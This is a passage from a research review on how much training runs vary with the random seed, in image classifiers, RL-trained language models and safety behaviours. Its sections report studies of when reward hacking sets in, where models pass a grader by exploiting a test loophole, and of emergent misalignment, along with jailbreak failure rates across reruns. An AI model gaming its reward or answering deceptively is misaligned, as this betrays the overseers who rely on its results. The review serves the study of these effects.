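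Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models never succeeded on the 40-digit numbers. Above a certain size, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run 0%, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 50% to 70% across three model sizes. The average score then rises smoothly, from 27% to 45% to 63%. Someone who trains one model of each size might see 0%, 0% and 90%, and conclude that the skill needs the largest size. With different seeds, the same experiment might give 0%, 90% and 0%.

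The runs still formed two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure based on the loss, so strict grading did not cause the split. Strict grading could have made a smooth improvement look sudden, because a 40-digit answer counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong.

Training large models 80 times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues approximated separate runs. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then continued training on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

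| Share of MMLU in the training data | Outcome over 80 seeds (0.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0%, because they don't answer in the required format |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% (the level of guessing) or better |

The runs at 10% differ mainly in whether they learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This difference was not visible in the overall training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds. With three times as many weights, all 80 runs learned the format at 10%. So runs vary most when a model has barely enough capacity or data for a skill, and a larger model or more examples can remove the variation.

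More capacity did not have this effect when the data allowed two rules. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" All the question examples in training fit both rules. Other training sentences could favor either rule, and in this comparison 90% of them favored the correct one.

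Three-layer models scored around 70% on test sentences that separate the rules, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied their rule more consistently, but which rule still depended on the seed. Even when all the other sentences favored the correct rule, some runs learned the simpler one.

### Telling luck from a real difference

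Two sets of runs can disagree equally often for different reasons. In the table below, four runs answer four questions, and a cross marks a wrong answer.

| Question | Set 1: A | B | C | D | Set 2: E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| 2 | | | ✗ | ✗ | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| 3 | ✗ | | ✗ | | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| 4 | | ✗ | | ✗ | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

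In both sets, half the runs get each question wrong, and two runs differ on two thirds of the questions on average. We can therefore tell the sets apart by the spread of their scores, but not by their average disagreement. In the first set, the runs get different questions wrong but the same number overall, so no run is better than another. In the second, the errors are concentrated in two runs, which score much worse than the others.

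Testing on more questions makes it easier to tell whether runs differ by chance on each question or because they learned different rules. If every answer is an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 5 points on 100 questions and 0.5 points on 10,000. If the seed picks one of two rules with equal probability, and one rule gets every question right while the other gets every question wrong, the standard deviation is 50 points however many questions there are.

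To estimate how much networks trained with different seeds really differ, an engineer can test them all on the same inputs and subtract the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance of the error rate. This method for separating luck from quality, described earlier, found real differences among the BERT-large runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* applies it to unfamiliar inputs. For 1,000 ResNet-18s, the estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on a set of sketches. Jordan leaves the reason for the increase open, but underspecification would explain it.

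When only the average score is available, we can still calculate an upper limit on the spread from independent errors. If the average accuracy on n inputs is p, that spread can't be greater than √(p(1 − p)/n). The next table applies this limit to the image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues, using 50,000 photographs per test. BiT is a larger classifier that Google pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, and the researchers fine-tuned it 30 times.

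| Photographs | ResNet-50: spread (points) | Limit from luck | BiT: spread (points) | Limit from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pixelated | 2.4 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Altered contrast | 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Altered brightness | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

On ordinary photographs, luck can account for the whole spread in accuracy between runs. With pixelation, altered contrast or motion blur, the spread is about 4 to 13 times what luck could produce, so some runs are better than others at handling these images. The runs differ little, if at all, on images with altered brightness. The differences between BERT runs reported by McCoy and colleagues are also too large to be luck. The spread on sentences with subject and object swapped was 17 points, and luck could produce at most 5 even on a set of only 100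 sentences.

D'Amour and colleagues compared the observed spread in accuracy among runs with the spread they would expect if errors were distributed at random among the runs. For the ResNet-50s on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, random errors would rarely produce a spread as large as the observed one (p = 0.002). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they would do so about a fifth of the time (p = 0.203). But the ObjectNet spread was only 0.2 points, so a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance can still be too small to matter.

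In the speech study, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged the test set of recordings in different accents from 2,333 to 8,998. For a single model, the uncertainty in the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's shrank ninefold. The spread of that ratio between seeds hardly changed (1.27 before and 1.22 after), as expected if the models really differ.

Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, with a typical error of about 30%, and can easily miss a rare outcome. Results on a hundred sentences built from one template may also flip together because the runs differ on that template, which doesn't show that they differ on other sentences.

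The result also applies only to the kind of input tested. Suppose two rules give different answers on a share s of the test inputs, and a network is equally likely to learn either one, depending on the seed. If one rule is right on all of those inputs and the other is wrong, this adds a spread of s/2 to test accuracy. When s is 1%, the added spread is 0.5 points, well above the 0.15 points that luck produces on CIFAR-10's test set. When s is 0.1%, it is 0.05 points, and the combined spread rises only from 0.15 to 0.16. To detect that increase reliably, an engineer would need thousands of runs, or a few runs and a test set made up of the inputs on which the rules differ.

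## Does reinforcement learning make small differences larger?

In supervised training, the network's answers don't affect the data. Two runs of an image classifier may see the photographs in different orders, but both see every photograph with its correct label, so a run that starts badly still gets the examples that would correct it. The same holds for pretraining a language model on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by acting, and it learns only from the rewards for actions it took. A chance difference between two runs early in training can therefore change the data each one collects later.

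### A learner that stops looking

Suppose a learner can choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The learner tries each action once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far.

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays nothing | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | Picks A forever |
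| Pays nothing | Pays | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | Picks B forever |
| Pays nothing | Pays nothing | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | Keeps whichever action pays first |
| Pays | Pays | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | Can end with either action |

In the first row, A's average drifts toward 0.5 but never reaches zero, while B's stays at zero because the learner never tries B again. At least one run in five therefore keeps choosing the worse action permanently. Including the third row raises the figure to about 29% if the learner breaks ties by tossing a coin, since A then gives the first reward in about 45% of that row's runs.

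The feedback loop causes the failure, since noisy rewards alone would almost never do so. If the learner were given the results of 1,000 tries of each action, A would look better than B in only a few cases per million.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a version of this example as the classic argument against purely greedy learning, and cites proofs that such failures still have a substantial probability even when the learner first tries each action many times. In the proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), as in this example, unlucky first samples mislead the learner about the other actions, and the rewards from its chosen action never correct the mistake.

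In reinforcement learning, a rounding error can change the text a model learns from. A language model chooses each token by comparing a random number with the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6000001 in one run and 0.5999999 in another, and otherwise says "no". If the random number is 0.6, the first run writes "yes" and the second writes "no". The rest of each response depends on that word, so one response may earn the full reward and the other nothing. In supervised training, a difference in the last digit takes many steps to grow, but here a single random draw can turn it into a different training example. Such near misses are rare for any one token, but a long run generates millions of tokens.

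### Simulated robots

Researchers noticed large differences between seeds in reinforcement learning well before they applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged animal to run ten times, with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each. The two averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. That p-value is probably too small, because successive points on a learning curve are not independent. But the spread between runs was large. Five runs of another algorithm on the same task had an average score of 3,888, with a 95% confidence interval from 2,288 to 5,131.

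According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

Some of the variation could come from the simulator rather than the learner. *GzDRL* (2026) rules this out with a simulator that always computes the same result from the same state. The learning curves of five training runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely.

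These experiments used small networks that started from random weights. Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a network that can already do much of the task, so its runs may vary less.

### Repeated runs on language models

Few studies have repeated reinforcement learning on a language model often enough to measure reliably how much the results vary between runs. Most of the evidence comes from three-seed checks in the appendices of papers that propose a new training method. Nearly all of these checks include runs of a standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and an automatic grader scores them. The update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

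*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *QLPO* (2026) and *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) each report three runs of plain GRPO, mostly or entirely on mathematics problems.

| Source and model size | Measure | Average ± spread | Spread relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 7 billion weights | Accuracy (%) | 58.9 ± 0.44 | 0.7% |
| *QLPO*, 7 billion | Accuracy (%) | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 0.7% |
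| *QLPO*, 7 billion | Response length | 9,256 ± 1,076 | 12% |
| *QLPO*, 3 billion | Accuracy (%) | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 1.6% |
| *QLPO*, 3 billion | Response length | 2,095 ± 245 | 12% |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, 7 billion | Solved in one try (%) | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 7% |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, 7 billion | Solved at least once in 256 tries (%) | 45.2 ± 2.3 | 5% |

Accuracy varied by only about half a point in most rows, but response length varied by 12%. A likely reason is that the reward depended on correct answers and not on length, so length could drift during training. This would be another case of underspecification.

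Behavior that the reward doesn't measure directly can vary even more. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three seeds each, using a "dependence gap" to judge whether a model's behavior depends on its reasoning. With the objective that rewards accuracy, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. With the objective that rewards faithful reasoning, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Either objective could have looked better if each had been run only once.

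*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats five post-training procedures on three models with three random seeds. A model's agreement with Democratic positions typically deviated between seeds by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. Direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and so has no feedback loop, generally reduced sensitivity to the seed.

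Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread, which matters when comparing methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, advises against claiming a two-point gain in accuracy from a single seed. That advice looks too strict if the spread is 0.5 points, because two equally good methods would rarely differ by two points. But *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents to search for information, reports spreads of up to 1.6 points between seeds. With a spread of 1.6 points, the difference between two single runs would have a spread of about 2.3 points, so a two-point gain could easily be luck.

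### When does cheating take over?

The largest set of repeated runs concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights. In most runs, the grader had a loophole. It would accept code that passed a test function the model had written itself. They measured the onset of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

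They trained the larger model ten times under each of eight recipes. A recipe fixed the prompts and their order, so the runs differed mainly in which responses the model happened to sample. To see how much the onset varied, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the median onsets. One group's median missed the other's by 23.5% on average. For a recipe that put the most hackable prompts last, the figure was 45%. (For the recipe with the lowest learning rate it was zero, perhaps because most of those runs never reached the threshold and so counted as reaching it at the final step.)

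Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict when hacking begins, despite the variation between runs. It gives each prompt three probabilities, for a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws responses at random and adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards. A rewarded hack on one prompt can also make hacking more likely on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. The simulator contains no rounding errors or neural network weights, which suggests that random sampling and reinforcement are enough to produce much of the variation.

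The onset measures timing, though. A large spread doesn't show that some runs would have stayed honest with more training.

### When the generator and the trainer round differently

Reinforcement learning systems usually run two programs on the same weights. The first generates responses quickly, and the second recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights. The programs add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The second program therefore computes its update as if the responses had been sampled from its own probabilities rather than the first program's.

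*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) distinguishes two harms of the mismatch. It biases the gradient, and weights tuned for the trainer's arithmetic may not be the best ones for the generator that users talk to.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of differences between the generator's and trainer's probabilities by using a generator that matches the trainer to the last bit. With the standard generator, the average difference was small, but for a few tokens the two probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. In one experiment with a 30-billion-weight model, the standard run improved until about step 280, and then its reward on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached 0.534. With a smaller model, all three matched runs, each with a different seed,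 stayed stable.

In the first ten steps with the small model, 17.3% of the changes in token probability already went in the wrong direction, meaning that a token became less probable when the update should have made it more probable, or the reverse. With matched programs, no changes went in the wrong direction.

Removing only part of the mismatch can be enough to prevent collapse. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared running each program compiled and uncompiled, two modes that round intermediate results at different points. Training was stable when both programs ran in the same mode and collapsed when they ran in different modes. Changing the rounding in only one part of the trainer, the calculation that encodes each token's position, prevented collapse in all four models tested. Yet it reduced the average discrepancy by only 3% to 22% in the three models where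 this was measured. The average size of the mismatch is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, and the study doesn't establish which property matters instead.

To save time, many systems also let the generator use old weights while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared this delay with rounding. They trained a 0.6-billion-weight model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, three times per setting. They then measured the KL divergence between the result and a normally trained model, in units of the divergence between two independent normal runs. The table shows the results of training without any correction.

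| Generator | Divergence after 40 steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 46.5% |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| Starting weights throughout | 345 | 0.2% |

The discrepancy from rounding stayed roughly constant during training, so it biased every update by a similar amount. The discrepancy from lag grew, because each biased update moved the trainer farther from the generator, which biased the next update more. Corrections that reweight each token or subtract the expected bias brought the 8-bit runs back to a divergence of about 1, but the best result with old weights was still about 2.

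The fixes remove a fault that recurs from seed to seed, but results still vary between seeds. Even with no mismatch, two normal runs end up a measurable distance apart, as Li and colleagues' unit shows. Using the more precise 16-bit format FP16 in both programs also "greatly reduces the mismatch", according to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but doesn't eliminate it.

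### What holds runs together

Lock-in requires the learner to stop trying the better action. If the learner in the earlier example picked at random in 10% of its steps, it would try B about once every 20 steps. After an unlucky start, B would need ten more tries, on average, to bring its success rate above 0.5. Most runs with an unlucky start would therefore learn that B is better within a few hundred steps. Language models explore in a similar way because they sample their responses, but training gradually reduces this exploration. For example, the probability of a response might fall from 10% to 0.1%.

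Exploration matters less when there are many good options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that greedy learners, which always choose the action that looks best so far, can do well when they have many actions, because the large number leads them to explore without being designed to. Most prompts have many acceptable responses, so a run that neglects one can still find another.

Large batches also average out luck. A learner that tried each action 50 times before choosing would start out preferring A in about 16% of runs, and one that tried each 500 times would do so in fewer than one run in 1,000. But this works only for behavior that is already common. If one response in 1,000 exploits a loophole, a batch of 256 responses contains an exploit 23% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 does 64% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt can make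 hacking start earlier, but it didn't make the onset clearly more consistent. The median onset in five runs differed from the median in the other five by 17% and 28% in two recipes with 16 responses per prompt, by 40% with 32 and by 22% with 64.

A pretrained starting point limits how much runs can differ by chance, since they all begin with the same skills and habits. *WinDOM* (2026), which studies models that locate items on a computer screen, shows that the choice of starting model matters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model failed because most early responses broke the required format and so carried little information about the task. Starting from a model that had already had long supervised fine-tuning didn't work well either, and further reinforcement learning didn't help.

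A shared starting point doesn't determine the outcome, however. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, models that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset. Changing only the order of the prompts also affected the onset, which came almost twice as late, on average, with four orders the researchers chose using their simulator as with four ordinary ones.

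## Do refusals and other safety behaviors survive a rerun?

Post-training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers then test the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around them. They usually test one model and treat the result as a property of the training recipe. This inference holds only if a second model trained with the same recipe would fail on the same prompts.

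Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 language models with a billion weights each. Models that shared a pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts. The failures overlapped much less between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and reusing the seed made little difference.

### How the experiment compared models

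The pretrained models came from DataDecide, a public collection of training runs on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text and the choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, the collection has three runs of 100 billion tokens that differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 pretrained models the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that includes examples of refusals and then direct preference optimization. They did this twice per model, with seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

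Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier called WildGuard labeled each answer as a refusal or a failure to refuse. This gives every model a failure rate for each prompt. To compare two models, the researchers correlated their failure rates across the prompts. The next table shows made-up rates for three models on four prompts.

| Prompt | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
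|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | 70% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 50% |

X and Y fail equally often overall, but on different prompts, and their correlation is −0.8. Z fails 10 percentage points more often than X on every prompt, and its correlation with X is 1. The correlation measures whether two models have their higher failure rates on the same prompts, and ignores how often each fails overall.

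### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If the true rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate typically misses it by about 11 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20)). Two sets of 20 answers from the very same model would therefore correlate at less than 1. A formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 removes this effect:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

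A model's reliability is the expected correlation between two such sets of its own answers. To estimate it, the researchers split each model's 20 answers into two halves and correlated the halves' failure rates. Failure rates from 10 answers are noisier than those from 20, so they converted the half-sample correlation h into 2h/(1 + h), which raises 0.90 to 0.947, for example.

In the first batch of twelve models, two models built on the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Dividing by the reliability, which was around 0.945, corrects for sampling noise and gives 0.984. For models from different pretraining seeds, the raw correlation was 0.767 and the corrected one 0.811. Sampling noise therefore explains most of the gap from 1 for models that share a pretraining run, but only about a fifth of the gap for models from different seeds.

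### Which prompts get through

The table shows averages over all 25 recipes. The third column covers the prompts on which one model failed at least 90% of the time, and gives the share on which the other model also failed that often. The last column covers the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often, and gives the other model's failure rate on those prompts divided by the first model's.

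| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Near-certain failures in common | Relative failure rate on the weakest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.994 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.919 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by another 0.032. The three rows were in the same order for every recipe. On the main recipe, the drop from a new pretraining run was 0.171 for models with a billion weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.204 with 150 million. It was also about the same when the researchers replaced the refusal examples with ones from other public datasets.

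Models agree on some prompts largely regardless of their training, because nearly every model refuses the plainest harmful requests and fails on the most effective jailbreaks. For a subset of 1,212 prompts, the researchers could estimate how hard each request and each style of jailbreak was in general. After they subtracted both estimates, the drop from the first row to the second grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

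However, the last column suggests that the paper's title is a little strong. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. The ranking of prompts changes most between runs. Among 91 jailbreak styles, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

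The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each run's second model to the reference with the most similar failure rates. All 75 matches were correct, and 98% were correct with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar test identified the data recipe in 24 of 50 cases, compared with 2 expected by chance.

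### Pretraining again from the same seed

We can't tell from these results why pretraining runs differ, because a new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. Chang and colleagues therefore reran one DataDecide run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. The two reruns used the same type of GPU and the same software, so only hardware nondeterminism could make them differ from each other. Both used a different GPU type and software version from the original run.

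| Models compared | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| The two reruns | 0.851 |
| Second rerun and original | 0.842 |
| First rerun and original | 0.839 |
| Different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |

The three pairs of runs with the same seed have an average correlation of 0.844, which is 0.030 higher than for runs with different seeds. That increase is less than a fifth of the gap between runs with different seeds and models that share a run. Part of it may not come from the seed. The first rerun correlated at 0.827 and 0.829 with the two released runs that had other seeds, only about 0.011 below its correlation with the run it copied. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

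In separate test runs from the same seed, nearly all the arrays of weights differed after one step, by 2.5 millionths of their size. By step 100 the difference had grown to about 2%, an average growth of roughly 9% per step. At the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun and the original was 1.34 times the size of the weights, compared with 1.42 for two runs with different seeds. Two unrelated lists of weights of equal size are √2, or about 1.41, apart on this scale, so the rerun finished almost as far from the original as a run with a different seed would have.

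The seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, and two further runs separated these effects. One combined the starting weights of one released run with the data order of another, and the second did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting weights, 0.822 between models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

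Rounding differences in post-training had no measurable effect on which prompts got through, unlike those in pretraining. The researchers post-trained the main recipe's models a second time with the same seeds but split the computation among GPUs differently, which changed the order of additions. The corrected correlation between the first and second versions was 0.9999. This fits the evidence that training is most sensitive near its start, though the earlier experiments mostly measured loss barriers rather than behavior.

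### How often a model fails

Chang and colleagues found that the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate among the 150 models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The recipe matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on, probably because differences on individual prompts largely cancel in an average over thousands of them.

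The shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. The two sources of randomness together account for about as much as the recipe does. Ranking two recipes by testing one model from each gives the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. A single model's rate is typically 3.4 points from its recipe's average, while the averages of the 25 recipes have a spread of only 3.5 points. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the typical error falls to 2.0 points.

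### What could weaken the result

WildGuard counts many refusals as failures. In an audit of 400 responses, people judged about 30% to be failures to refuse, while WildGuard flagged 55%. Two models from the same pretraining run write very similar answers, so the classifier could make the same mistake on both and inflate their agreement. To check, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote which. With these labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). With WildGuard's labels, the difference on the same responses was 0.203. The human labels support the finding, but the interval is wide enough that the classifier could account for much of the difference.

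The work is a preprint from October 2026. All the models belong to one family and went through one post-training pipeline, which left out the reinforcement learning stages that many developers use. The same-seed test repeated one pretraining run of one recipe. The intervals around its results account for variation across prompts but not across runs.

The researchers also departed from their plan once. They had registered a rule to stop if their post-training failed to match a published model's refusal rates, and it missed by 5.2 points on one of seven prompt sources. They continued because two of their own post-training runs with different seeds were 5.6 points apart on the same source. A later check supported that decision, and the mismatch should not affect the comparison between pairs because every model went through the same pipeline.

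The most important open question is how model size affects whether refusals survive a rerun. Runs of the larger PolyPythias models became more alike late in training than runs of the smaller ones did, so pretraining runs of large commercial models might agree more on what to refuse. Testing this would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite one project in which each pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

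### Fine-tuning seeds and harmfulness

Many companies fine-tune a model that already refuses harmful requests instead of pretraining their own. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, five times each with different seeds. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

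Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, whatever the seed, but the seed affected the size of the increase. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through the data scored 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

That nine-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. With 440 requests and an average rate near 0.78, independent chance variation on each request gives a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. At that level, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by nine points or more about 1% of the time. But Fraser and colleagues compared 20 combinations of model, data and training length, each at two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and this gap was the most extreme of the 40 results. Scores also varied when they repeated the test five times on one unchanged model, because the model picks its words partly at random.

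How safe a fine-tuned model looks can depend as much on the test as on the seed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on grade-school math, looked much safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Rerunning with more seeds would not resolve the disagreement between the two tests.

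### Models that look alike until the next stage

Two models can score the same after one stage of training and respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a model with a billion weights after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% more, from a different source. One copy trained on web pages, for example, and another on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All six then went through the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same preference optimization, which rewarded helpful answers.

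After fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general knowledge. Preference optimization then reduced refusals in both, by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task also reduced refusals, by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy, although both learned the task about equally well (59.4% and 58.7% correct).

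These copies differ in their data, so the result shows path dependence rather than sensitivity to tiny changes. The order of the data also mattered. Two copies were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. The one trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points across three tests, while the other lost 35.9.

Lu and colleagues matched the copies on average scores. Chang and colleagues found that models with similar averages can fail on different prompts, so the copies may have differed before the last stage in ways that a prompt-by-prompt comparison would have shown.

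The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and its protection shrank as the last stretch of text became a smaller share of pretraining. The protection was 9.1 points when that share was 1%, 3.0 points at 0.1% (with a spread of 4.5 between seeds) and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. Adding 500 million tokens to a model pretrained on trillions would have little effect.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds

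In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in twelve open models with up to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for each. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The effect is the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, and an asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

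| Model | Weights (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein report emergent misalignment with both seeds in two models, with only one seed in three, and with neither in the rest. But the significance threshold exaggerates the difference between seeds. Llama's effect of 0.99 with the first seed missed the threshold, while Qwen3-235B's effect of 1.02 passed it. All five models that showed misalignment with at least one seed scored lower after training on insecure code with both seeds, and the larger of each model's two effects was 1.2 to 2.9 times the smaller.

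The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were equivalent, one or the other would still do this about one time in 16, so it may be luck. The seed could also have set something all the models shared, such as the order of the examples, but two seeds are too few to tell.

The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds in Qwen3-235B, where the last saved version before misalignment appeared came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 of about 40 with both seeds. The onset of reward hacking similarly varies across repeated reinforcement learning runs.

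When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the twelve models on reckless medical advice, which is more directly connected to the tested behavior, all of them became significantly less aligned. Seeds seem to matter most when an effect is marginal. Similarly, only some runs learned the multiple-choice format when the training data contained barely enough examples of it.

Other evidence suggests that the starting model and the data largely determine the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a run that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions. They found no strong example. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor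 properties of the training data had a large influence on whether misalignment appeared. This is compatible with the first study, which kept the data fixed and varied the schedule.

Few studies of emergent misalignment repeat their runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out variation between runs. It finds no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). The studies used different models and data, and when seed effects are as large as those in the table, one run per combination isn't enough to establish whether size affects susceptibility.

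### Telling a training effect from a rerun inside the model

Reruns also matter to researchers who study what post-training changed inside a model. Chen and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning with its own reruns, used a counting argument to show why a few reruns provide only weak statistical evidence.

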